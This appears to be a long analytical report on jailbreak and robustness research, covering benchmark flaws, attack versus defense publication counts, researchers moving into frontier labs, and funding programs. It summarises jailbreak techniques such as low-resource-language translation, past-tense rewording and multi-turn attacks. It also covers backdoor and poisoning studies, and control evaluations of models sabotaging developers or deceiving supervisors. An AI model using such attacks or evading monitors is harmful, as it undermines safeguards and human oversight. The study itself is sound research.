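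Small reported gains may not be real. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0 percent, the highest of the eight, when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7 percent, the lowest, when another model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. The team read 50 answers from Vicuna, one of the models, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

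The same team sent Llama 2 each harmful request 100 times without a jailbreak. The stricter judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, compared with none in the main test. A new attack that needs 100 attempts should therefore have to beat asking the same question 100 times. The team hasn't checked this judge against human labels, so these figures are also uncertain.

Publishing attacks may help criminals too. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns jailbreak papers into working code so that researchers can compare them fairly. The paper acknowledges that this could make misuse easier. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) gives the common reply that many jailbreaks and uncensored models already exist and that its own attacks are no more powerful.

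The reply is reasonable, but if an attack gives criminals nothing new, its authors need another reason to think it gives researchers something new. Here they have one, because they were studying why safety training fails when a request changes form. The reply also doesn't cover an attack that is the only one able to get past a safeguard, such as the best classifiers for weapons questions.

Some colleagues objected to Rando's argument, telling him that even incremental work brings people into the field and builds up knowledge. He largely agrees, but would like newcomers to work on more promising problems where possible. Repeating a known attack is probably good training for a student, whether or not the result deserves a conference paper.

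### Counting attacks and defenses

Attack research may also take effort away from defense. Zhang, of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, counted the attack and defense papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy research. After removing duplicates, he found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a second group of 15 surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

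These ratios are less reliable than they look because averaging ratios exaggerates an imbalance. For example, a survey with a ratio of 4 to 1 and another with 1 to 4 average more than 2 to 1. Adding up all the papers in the 15 surveys gives 1.68 to 1.

The ratio also depends on which reviews are included. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 1.40 attack papers for every defense paper. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out instead a review of mathematically guaranteed defenses, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers, raises it to 1.92. The second group includes four surveys on language models, with ratios from 0.81 to 5.13.

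Among the papers Zhang counted, attacks outnumbered defenses by 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security and 3 to 1 at IEEE S&P, both leading security conferences. At the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, defenses were slightly more common. How easy it is to publish an attack may therefore depend on where a researcher submits it.

Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to reviewers holding attacks and defenses to different standards. An attack only has to work once, on one version of one model, while a defense has to work against many attacks and on many models without making the system much less useful. Academics are also better placed to demonstrate a flaw in a laboratory than to build and maintain protection for a commercial product.

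Developers have good reason to keep their defenses secret and seldom publish them, so the literature includes fewer defenses than are in use. Outsiders, by contrast, can publish an attack because it exposes a flaw. Nobody outside the companies knows how many unpublished defenses they have, but 126 in the areas covered by the 16 reviews would make the totals for attacks and defenses equal.

The count is therefore weak evidence that researchers as a whole neglect defense, but better evidence that they share too little knowledge about defenses. Zhang makes this point in reply to the objection that the field needs to use existing defenses better, not develop more of them. Private engineering may protect customers, but other researchers can't examine it or build on it. Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers, and he leaves open how to encourage defense.

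### Why language models are harder to study

Paper counts are also a poor measure of whether either side is learning anything. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) warns that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of its four authors, have broken many published defenses, so the warning doesn't reflect a dislike of attacks.

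"Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" argues that robustness problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problem of models being fooled by small changes to images. That older problem is still unsolved. The table summarizes the contrast. Jailbreaks are one of the paper's six case studies.

| | Small changes to images | Jailbreaks |
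|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The classifier gives the wrong label | The model gives a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition |
| Limit on the attacker | For example, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range | No agreed limit on the text, and some attackers can retrain the model |
| Finding strong attacks | Gradients lead to them fairly directly | Automated search is inefficient, and human experts often do better |
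| Cost of a defense | Lower accuracy on a fixed test | Less help with an open-ended range of tasks |

The limit on pixel changes made sense because an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog hasn't fooled the classifier. No similar limit suits jailbreaks, because some answers are unacceptable whatever the prompt. But without any limit, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage word for word would count as an attack, even though it reveals no new weakness.

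Evaluation can also become circular, because researchers often use one language model to judge whether another's answers are harmful. Suppose the judge misses 20 percent of harmful answers, and a defense uses the same judge to block harmful answers. The defense blocks every answer the judge flags, so its measured attack success rate is zero, even though 20 percent of the harmful answers still get through.

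Rando and colleagues argue that a rule such as "never explain how to build a bomb" is very hard to define or check, because an attacker can split the request into harmless-looking questions. They are responding to the view, held by some researchers, that jailbreaks should be easier to solve than image attacks because a chatbot only has to follow that kind of rule, while an image classifier must recognize guacamole in the right pictures and not in others.

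Some researchers see two good reasons to write an attack paper. One is to demonstrate a real security problem, which can be worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm precisely. The other is to improve scientific understanding, which they think requires a narrow, well-defined problem. They want authors to state which reason applies so that reviewers can judge the paper by it.

### Smaller problems and fixed models

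Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis and say more about the remedy. They want more researchers to study simple objectives that can be measured reliably. For example, a team could test whether an attack makes a model use a particular slur. A program can detect a slur much more easily than it can judge whether chemistry advice is dangerous.

They also propose training a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a hidden input. The researchers know that a successful input exists because they put it there. If an attack method fails to get the key, the fault therefore lies with the method, not with an ambiguous judge or an unbreakable model. In ordinary jailbreak tests, researchers can't tell which of these explains a failure.

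*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), a good example of this approach, trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could measure how much worse the models performed after a jailbreak. To test this on harmful tasks, they ask developers for research access to models without safety training.

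Schwinn and colleagues want academics to concentrate on open models, partly because making even a 7-billion-parameter model robust is still an unsolved problem. They accept that closed products matter too, and suggest research APIs that keep fixed model versions available for a guaranteed period so that other teams can repeat the tests.

The main objection to studying simple problems, which proponents of this work discuss, is that it can distract researchers from real ones. People found that they could jailbreak many leading models just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, which automated attacks had not revealed. A field that only searched for hidden keys would probably have missed this. But the two kinds of work can coexist, and the proponents present theirs as a complement to research on real problems.

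They were too pessimistic in predicting that independent teams would break far fewer defenses for language models than for image classifiers because the work takes so much computing and effort. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defenses later that year. But most of that team worked for frontier developers, so academics may still lack the resources for this work.

### Testing the whole system

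Wang and colleagues would take red-teaming in almost the opposite direction, by making it more realistic. They distinguish a model from a product, which is an application built on the model, and from a system, which also includes monitoring, engineering staff and users. They think red teams should test whether a product breaks its own safety rules, because the right rules depend on the product's purpose. For example, a novelist's assistant may need to describe a murder, but a children's math tutor should not describe one.

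They would also prioritize attacks spread over a conversation, because models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks are still highly vulnerable to longer ones. Red teams should attack the monitoring too, by trying to complete a forbidden task without setting off an alarm.

Summary scores can mislead because they depend on which attacks a team tries. A team that finds one working jailbreak and stops can report an attack success rate of 100 percent. If it also tries 99 attacks that fail, the rate drops to 1 percent, although the product is just as vulnerable.

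All this is good advice for a developer, but most outsiders can't see the system. The objections Wang and colleagues discuss don't include this one. Rando and colleagues warn that complicated, secret defenses protect users but prevent rigorous and repeatable tests. Schwinn and colleagues add that academics know too little about commercial safeguards to design realistic imitations.

Outsiders can do some system-level research, such as attacking a product over long conversations or building simulated websites and computers to test agents in. But they need an invitation to study a real monitor, so this research suits developers and the evaluators they invite better than it suits most academics.

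### A test for attack papers

Rando's advice for jailbreak papers includes attacking systems that someone claims are robust, avoiding variations on known weaknesses and exploring new kinds of product. Combining this with the two position papers' emphasis on scientific understanding and repeatable measurement gives a simple test. An attack paper adds value if it does at least one of the following:

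1. It reveals a new class of flaw. A new fictional scenario for a role-play jailbreak doesn't qualify, but the first attack through a new type of input might.
2. It refutes a claim that a system or defense is robust.
3. It measures a trend, by applying the same attacks and the same rule for success to several models or over time.
4. It explains a cause. Willison (2026) describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models can't reliably tell their own privileged text from a user's, apparently because they rely partly on its style. This helps explain prompt injection in general.

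*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes an attack that was clearly worth publishing. A top security conference had accepted a paper proposing a defense for image classifiers, and Carlini found a bug in its evaluation code. Changing one line to fix the bug cut the classifier's accuracy under attack to zero. The attack was technically trivial, but it refuted a claim that reviewers had accepted and other researchers might have relied on.

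By contrast, one result from Nguyen and colleagues' experiments would add little if someone published it as an advance. On Vicuna-7B, repeatedly rewriting a request beat DeepInception, a jailbreak that uses nested fiction, by 32 percentage points. Both methods were already known, and Vicuna was hardly a robust target, since even without a jailbreak, 24 percent of the requests got answers that the same judge rated harmful. A single comparison also doesn't establish a trend or explain why one method did better.

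When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method at most five answers and gave rewriting one search instead of five, rewriting fell 50 points behind. They present this reversal as a warning about benchmarks, which is much more useful than either ranking.

An attack that doesn't merit a paper may still be worth reporting to the developer. Other researchers learn very little from a small variation on an old jailbreak, but if it works on a product that people are using, the developer needs to know.

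## The move of robustness researchers into frontier labs

Refuting a robustness claim takes unusual skill, and some of the people with that skill now work for frontier labs. Nicholas Carlini was at Berkeley when he worked on the first of his well-known papers on adaptive attacks, at Google for the next two and at Anthropic for the latest.

### Carlini's reasons

Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, straight after his doctorate, so he has spent most of his career outside universities. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind. In March 2025, he announced in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was leaving for Anthropic.

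He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had kept publishing only by pushing them through regardless of the rules. He thinks research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default and that papers should be free of publicity and legalistic hedging, so his complaint was partly about how he could describe his results. He blamed DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues or direct managers, and kept the specifics private, so readers have only his side of the dispute.

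Before joining Anthropic, he had planned much of a new security nonprofit and found several potential funders, and he had briefly considered applying for faculty jobs. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people, and he could leave a company after two months without wasting donors' money or students' time.

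Carlini spent more than 20 hours talking to Anthropic staff before deciding whether to join. He concluded that the company publishes safety research and keeps private its work on training better models and designing products. But he acknowledged receiving assurances that others might not get, and advised never trusting a company completely.

Carlini committed to only one year at Anthropic, but he apparently stayed longer. In 2026, Willison noted reports that Carlini and Anthropic's heads of red-teaming and safeguards were going to a Commerce Department meeting about the Fable 5 dispute. One of the field's best-known critics of weak defenses was now helping a developer in a dispute about its own defenses.

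### Three other routes

Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, co-wrote with Carlini the 2019 guide to evaluating robustness. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and led Preparedness, the team that assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). In mid-2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. ThePrint's *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* reports that two other executives took over his team.

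Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 to work on how AI could change the way companies operate. In October he announced his return in a post saying that his departure had become "more of a sabbatical" (quoted in La Nación's *Prioridad central*, 2026). He now thinks the safety of increasingly capable AI has to be a central priority. He will work with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace and implications of AI progress.

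Madry's work at the lab has therefore been only partly about robustness. Preparedness was close to his earlier field, but his reasoning job was further from it, and his new job seems to be mostly about strategy. A lab that hires a robustness researcher can also decide what that person works on next.

Zico Kolter kept his job at Carnegie Mellon when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. In announcing the appointment, OpenAI (2024) listed his team's 2023 work on automatically bypassing models' safeguards among his qualifications. This appears to be the suffix attack that had worked on ChatGPT. He was still chairing the board's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

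Some researchers are affiliated with both a university and a frontier lab early in their careers. In the poisoning study, for example, Javier Rando's joint affiliation with ETH Zurich and Anthropic let him run pretraining experiments that few university groups could have paid for.

### The grantees of 2021 and 2022

These well-known cases are weak evidence of how common such moves are. A fairer test is to choose a group in advance and see where its members went. One such group is the nine university researchers who received robustness grants from the funder Open Philanthropy in 2021 and 2022: Madry, Kolter, David Wagner, Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar, Robin Jia, Cihang Xie, Ludwig Schmidt and Aditi Raghunathan.

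The table gives recent positions for three of the nine, with Carlini and Rando for comparison.

| Researcher | Grantee | Recent position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | Yes | OpenAI, on leave from MIT (October 2026) | Infobae |
| Kolter | Yes | Carnegie Mellon; OpenAI Foundation board; Gray Swan (September 2026 for the board) | OpenAI Foundation; OpenAI for the other two |
| Wagner | Yes | University of California, Berkeley (2025) | The Meta-SecAlign paper |
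| Carlini | No | Anthropic, apparently (2026) | Willison |
| Rando | No | Anthropic and ETH Zurich (2025) | The poisoning study |

Of the three grantees, one works at a lab, one oversees a lab from a university, and one was still at a university in 2025. Three people are too few to estimate a migration rate for the group. Deciding who counts as having moved also takes some judgment, because Madry is formally at MIT and Kolter isn't an OpenAI employee, but both are closely involved with OpenAI.

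A complete count would also be weak evidence about the field. If three of the nine had joined frontier labs and the nine were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar researchers who had moved would run from about 7 to 70 percent. But one funder chose the nine, so they weren't a random sample. Tsipras and Santurkar were Madry's doctoral students, so his decision could easily have influenced theirs.

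Broader hiring figures would provide a larger sample, but they would not isolate robustness researchers who move to frontier labs. In Communications of the ACM, Saurabh Bagchi writes that a large fraction of AI researchers go to industry once trained, though he gives no number. Even a precise figure would cover all of AI, and "industry" includes thousands of companies that have never trained a frontier model. Surveys of graduates' first jobs would also miss professors who leave mid-career, as Madry did, and researchers who move between labs.

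### What movers gain and the field loses

A researcher who joins a lab gets access to its models, compute and traffic, and can help install a safeguard instead of hoping that a developer adopts it. Pay presumably matters too, although Bagchi thinks people exaggerate the gap between labs and universities, since academic salaries in AI have risen.

When a robustness researcher joins a frontier lab, the most direct loss to the field is an independent critic. While Carlini worked for Google, he helped extract training data from ChatGPT and recover part of OpenAI's production models. At Anthropic he can still attack OpenAI's products if both companies allow it, but he can no longer check Claude independently.

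If ten specialists can do this work well and three labs hire three each, only one remains independent of all three. Each lab still has six useful critics at rival labs, and they may even have a motive to look harder for flaws. But they need their employer's permission to publish, and an employer might hesitate to give it if rivals could criticize its own models in return.

Universities also lose teachers. Wagner supervised Carlini's doctorate, so his teaching contributed indirectly to some of Carlini's later attacks. If a professor who trains one robustness specialist a year spends five years at a lab, up to five people may never enter the field, though some would find another supervisor. New students can't replace the people who train them, even though, as Bagchi notes, universities have a steady supply of talented students who will accept low pay early in their careers. Carlini says he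 is a better researcher than adviser, so his choice probably hurt universities less than Madry's did.

### What lab employees can say

Carlini's complaint about DeepMind is the best first-hand evidence of limits on publication, and it also shows why outsiders rarely notice them. He published many papers there, and outsiders counting them couldn't have known how hard he had to fight to publish them, or how many papers his less stubborn colleagues gave up on.

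Bagchi argues that academia is a better place for security research, citing Carlini's departure and Geoffrey Hinton's exit from Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Carlini's case supports this poorly, because he considered a faculty job but moved to another lab instead. His choice suggests that publication rules differ between companies and that access to models mattered more to him than complete freedom.

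Review by the employer can extend to personal writing. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he was taking a job designing Claude's character. He made clear that he spoke only for himself, but he showed the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it. He isn't a robustness researcher, and nothing suggests that either organization changed the text.

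OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is more serious. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* cites an Associated Press report that OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of breaking clear rules on confidential information. Korbak wrote that the company said it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was part of his job and that OpenAI had given him no details.

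OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety or speaking out. According to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, all three had posted publicly in September, either asking labs to slow down or pointing out risks. That timing fits the researchers' account but doesn't prove it, and a company can have good reasons to enforce confidentiality. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the details. The dismissals could still make other employees more cautious about helping outside evaluators, even when that is their job.

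### Joint roles

A joint role can avoid some of these losses, because the researcher still teaches and holds a position outside the company. It can also create conflicts of interest, and Kolter's are the most prominent.

Kolter's committee has the formal power to halt the release of a model it considers unsafe (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of their agreements with the company. He sits on the nonprofit's board but can only observe the for-profit company's board meetings. This role gives an academic more influence over a frontier lab than almost any published attack could.

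In return, Kolter can say much less in public about OpenAI, one of the most important companies in his field. He wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that by mid-September he hadn't commented publicly on that year's security incidents at OpenAI. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, the moderator asked how likely it was that OpenAI was running an agent with access to its own weights. Kolter first said he probably couldn't answer, then said it wasn't happening as far as he knew.

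Kolter's role at Gray Swan adds a commercial conflict. He helps oversee OpenAI's safety while advising a company he co-founded that sells tests to labs and publishes rankings of their models. OpenAI could favor Gray Swan as a supplier, Gray Swan could treat OpenAI leniently, or Kolter could learn about OpenAI's plans in ways that would benefit Gray Swan's work with its rivals. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened, but the arrangement would be easier to trust if OpenAI and Gray Swan published what they pay each other and which decisions Kolter stays out of.

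Start-ups like Gray Swan have an advantage over university labs in that they can put defenses into use. Kolter says that Gray Swan sells its robustness product to ordinary businesses, such as a customer service company that doesn't want its chatbot writing code. Founders can therefore ship fixes without joining a frontier lab, but the fixes mostly don't reach the frontier models.

Government posts can create similar conflicts. While at OpenAI, alignment researcher Paul Christiano helped develop a central method for training language models from human feedback. After leaving in 2021, he founded a nonprofit and then went to work for CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and Kolter's committee. The OpenAI Foundation described his CAISI job in the present tense, so he may hold both positions. If he does, he would need to stay out of CAISI's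 work on OpenAI for that testing to count as independent.

### Moves back out

Some researchers also leave the labs, though not necessarily for universities. Mrinank Sharma, first author of the first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, has left Anthropic. In his farewell note, he reflected on how hard it is to let values guide one's actions and mentioned neither burnout nor a new job, according to NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma*. Infobae reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in which he called the company's culture broken.

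Robinson's essay shows that a former employee can criticize a company publicly with unusual knowledge of it. Such criticism is valuable, but it doesn't replace repeated testing. People who leave are free to talk about the models and traffic, but they no longer have access to them, so their knowledge soon goes out of date.

### Making fixes and checking them

The case for robustness researchers joining frontier labs is strongest for work that only a developer can do, such as designing classifiers that run on live traffic. Users are better off if the people designing those classifiers know how attackers think. Anthropic's classifiers improved partly because its own researchers looked for ways around them. On this view, a brilliant attacker who stays at a university mainly finds problems that less skilled people then have to fix.

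This assumes that the lab would otherwise lack the skill, which becomes less likely as it hires more people. If a lab has 50 good robustness researchers, one more adds 2 percent to that group. If only ten comparable people work independently, losing one removes 10 percent of them. These percentages don't settle whether the move does more good overall, since the new employee may get more done with the lab's compute, but each of the first few hires probably does much more good than the fiftieth.

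The move of researchers into labs is worse for checking whether the fixes work, because a lab can't independently check itself. Christiano (2026) seems to accept a version of this in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He took the job because he thought he could help reduce risk from inside, and he asks the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which people outside the labs have to verify.

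The terms of a move can limit the damage. MIT has held Madry's professorship while he is on leave, which makes it easier for him to return but doesn't help the students he would have taught in the meantime. Carlini got assurances about his research before he joined Anthropic. Labs could offer similar terms to everyone they hire to study robustness, including a written right to publish flaws after a fixed delay. Junior researchers need such terms more than Carlini did, since few of them could turn down a lab that refused them.

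## How funders have allocated robustness grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been one of the main philanthropic funders of researchers outside the labs. It publishes a short page on many of its grants, giving the amount, the recipient and usually a one-sentence purpose.

### The university grants of 2021 and 2022

Open Philanthropy recommended 13 robustness grants in these two years, to 12 researchers at eight universities. Besides the nine grantees already named, it supported Dawn Song at Berkeley, and Wieland Brendel and Matthias Hein at the University of Tübingen in Germany.

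Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, also lists some of them. Its entry *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Robin Jia's grant to August 2021. The grant covered adversarial robustness and how well models handle data unlike their training data.

The grant to Shibani Santurkar is less certain than the others. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* (2026), an entry in a third-party database, marks it as confirmed, but the automated check behind that label matched it to a grant of the same amount made to Dimitris Tsipras at the same university in the same month. The grant description names Santurkar, so there were probably two equal grants.

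| Researcher | University | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
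| Dawn Song | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan (postdoctoral) | Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

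The total is $5,717,648, or $5,386,856 without the Santurkar grant. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out that the funder doesn't publish all of its AI safety grants, so the total is best treated as a minimum.

Madry's grant made up a quarter of the money. Six of the others, worth about 45 percent of the total, were for what Open Philanthropy called early-career research, so it seems to have been paying to develop specialists as well as to get results. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same reason for nearly every grant, that robustness research was "a means to improve AI safety". It didn't explain on these pages how the research would improve safety.

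Three smaller or later grants also funded robustness research. Open Philanthropy recommended $575,000 for Matthias Bethge's work at Tübingen. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* lists another $114,000 for Xie to support two graduate students. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Latent Adversarial Training Project* describes a $45,000 grant for a language-model project led by Stephen Casper.

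#### What $330,000 buys

A typical grant of $330,000 over three years comes to $110,000 a year. If Xie's $114,000 was for one year, that is about enough for two graduate students.

It is also plenty for attack research on small models. The GCG suffix search took about 12 hours on two A100 processors, which would cost roughly $50 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining costs far more. The largest model in the poisoning study had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens. By the standard estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one such run takes about 2 × 10²² operations, or about 45,000 hours on an A100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed. That would cost about $90,000, most of a year's grant, and the study trained 72 models, though most were smaller.

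These grants suited the research of the time, when most robustness work used image classifiers that a university could train itself. The pages don't specify what access the researchers would need, but studying adversarial examples rarely required anyone's permission.

### The 2025 call

By 2025, Open Philanthropy was mainly worried about AI systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from API credits to a new professor's lab or a new nonprofit.

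The funder starred eight areas as its favorites. Four of them are closely related to robustness:

- Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, meaning inputs that lead an agent to pursue a goal its developer clearly tried to rule out.
- Backdoors and other stress tests, which check whether current safety methods catch or remove a backdoor that researchers have planted.
- Alternatives to adversarial training, such as circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, which looks for internal activations that cause bad behavior instead of looking for inputs.
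- White-box estimation of rare misbehavior, which uses a model's internals to estimate the probability of an output too rare to find by sampling.

Control evaluations, a fifth starred area, test whether monitoring and other restrictions would stop a model trying to sabotage its developer. Methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge were on the list but not starred.

#### What the funder preferred

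Open Philanthropy narrowed these topics considerably. For jailbreaks, it cared more about inputs that accidentally trigger misbehavior than about inputs that ask for something harmful, which it described as an interest in safety more than security. It also wanted research on "competent" violations, in which an agent works effectively towards the wrong goal, because it expected simple mistakes to disappear as models improved. It was more interested in rules that developers train into a model than in rules supplied in a prompt, so ordinary prompt injection was a lower priority.

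Much of the attack research on deployed chatbots would have been a poor fit because it concerned deliberate misuse, such as finding a new way to get weapons instructions from Claude. That work could still qualify, since the preferences for this topic were not strict requirements, but a project on agents that deceive their supervisors without being asked would have had a better chance.

For alternatives to adversarial training, the funder strictly required projects to improve the worst-case behavior of a single model rather than put filters or monitors around it. It argued that monitors have flaws too, and that human attackers or the models themselves might learn to evade them. This requirement would have excluded work like Constitutional Classifiers from that topic, although the funder was open to monitoring research in two other areas, control evaluations and probes.

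The requirement looks slightly misguided in hindsight, because some of the clearest published progress since then has come from classifiers and probes around the model. But developers were already paying for that work, and a philanthropic funder arguably does more good by backing a less popular approach, provided it has some chance of succeeding. The stronger objection is that academics have put a great deal of effort into single-model robustness without solving it, and the funder itself said that adversarial training generalizes poorly in language models.

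Applicants studying backdoors had to assume an attacker who fully controls the weights. A defender therefore can't prevent the attack by filtering the training data, and has to detect or remove the backdoor afterwards. The funder particularly wanted methods that recognize a triggering input while the model is running. It gave low priority to work on attackers with less control, such as one who can only alter the human ratings used in training. Applicants studying how to make models forget information also had to assume an attacker who has the weights, but not the forgotten information.

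These conditions suit academics, who can run the whole experiment on an open-weight model. The funder also invited them to check existing results, for example by repeating an experiment in which adversarial training failed to remove backdoors and sometimes made them worse.

Some of Open Philanthropy's other suggestions would be harder for outsiders. One was to search real agent activity for inputs that had triggered harmful goal-directed behavior. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the difficulty would be finding enough data, and the developers have most of it.

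#### What it paid for

The $40 million plan covered all 21 areas, so counting it as robustness funding would be wrong. Later grants are also hard to connect to the call. In December 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced a two-year, $412,500 grant for making AI agents safer and more reliable. The grant fits the call's themes and size range, but the money may have come from elsewhere in the funder's budget.

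FAR.AI received a much larger grant in September 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists it as $28,675,000 over three years to fund a bigger technical team, an internship and fellowship program, and a governance team. This is consistent with FAR.AI's January 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. According to the announcement, the money would help FAR.AI grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, working on robustness among other subjects.

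This grant is five times the size of the 13 university grants combined. Outsiders can't tell from the description how much will go to robustness, but a fifth would match the total those 12 researchers received.

A large general grant lets FAR.AI keep a team of specialists together, attack a new model soon after its release and change direction when the threats change. A professor with a three-year grant and two students can't easily do that. However, the 13 grants supported labs that train new specialists, and spread the risk over a dozen people with different ideas.

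### Industry and earlier government money

Besides Coefficient Giving, FAR.AI's backers included the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports. The fund started with more than $10 million, partly from the big developers. That is nearly twice the total of the university grants, but it covers AI safety research in general. FAR.AI's support shows that some of the money reached a group that works on robustness, but it doesn't show how much of the fund went to robustness overall.

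Industry donations are a sensible way to fund shared tools and methods. They are less suitable for funding tests of the donors' own products, unless someone independent chooses the projects and the researchers can publish whatever they find.

Governments have funded robustness research for years. The US defense research agency DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019, when the main concern was still adversarial examples for image classifiers and other perception systems. UK AISI has paid outside researchers through several programs. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call pointed applicants to three of them: grants for systemic AI safety, a bounty for new evaluations, and an academic engagement program. UK AISI later started the Alignment Project, but its budget isn't a good measure of robustness spending because the project mainly funds alignment research.

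### AI Forge

The most ambitious attempt to give academics both money and frontier access is AI Forge, which DARPA and the US National Science Foundation launched in June 2026 with help from CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, which the organizers developed after a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. Five concern robustness:

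1. Poisoned training data. DARPA assumes that nobody can guarantee clean data at internet scale. It wants ways to limit how much suspect data can influence a model, and tests that reveal a backdoor even when the poison itself can't be found.
2. Adaptive attackers. An AI attacker might probe a system thousands of times a second. A defense should recognize the probing, respond in proportion and make the attack more expensive, while staying usable for everyone else.
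3. Groups of agents. Agents should be able to keep cooperating safely, and isolate a member that an attacker has taken over.
4. Models that keep learning after deployment. These need to distinguish a real change in the world from planted data, and to unlearn malicious examples without starting again.
5. Measurement. Officials deciding whether to approve a system need repeatable tests, realistic threat models and common measures of performance under adaptive attack.

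DARPA funds work on these problems because it considers them underfunded, since they have no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is more convincing for some problems than for others. A company has little reason to certify a model for military use, but it has a clear reason to stop attackers from hijacking its agents or poisoning its training data. The companies helped choose the challenges, and they know which problems matter at the frontier. But they would also benefit if the government paid for work they would otherwise have to fund themselves.

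#### Terms

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) says to expect several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects of up to a year. These will be spread across robustness, interpretability and control, so robustness may get only one or two. Even the smallest award is almost seven times the yearly value of a typical Open Philanthropy grant. At the prices assumed above, it would pay for about eight of the $90,000 pretraining runs, before salaries, and the promised computing power could make the money go much further.

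The conditions are stricter too. DARPA intends participants to share intellectual property from the projects, preferably under a permissive open-source license. It told universities that couldn't accept this not to respond. Sharing should make it easier for other groups to test the results. Key researchers will probably have to be US citizens or permanent residents, which would exclude Tübingen and many talented people at American universities.

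DARPA also asked whether each university could handle classified or other controlled information. It describes the projects as fundamental research, which academics can normally publish, but some of the challenges involve defense systems whose weaknesses the government will presumably want to keep secret.

#### Companies and universities

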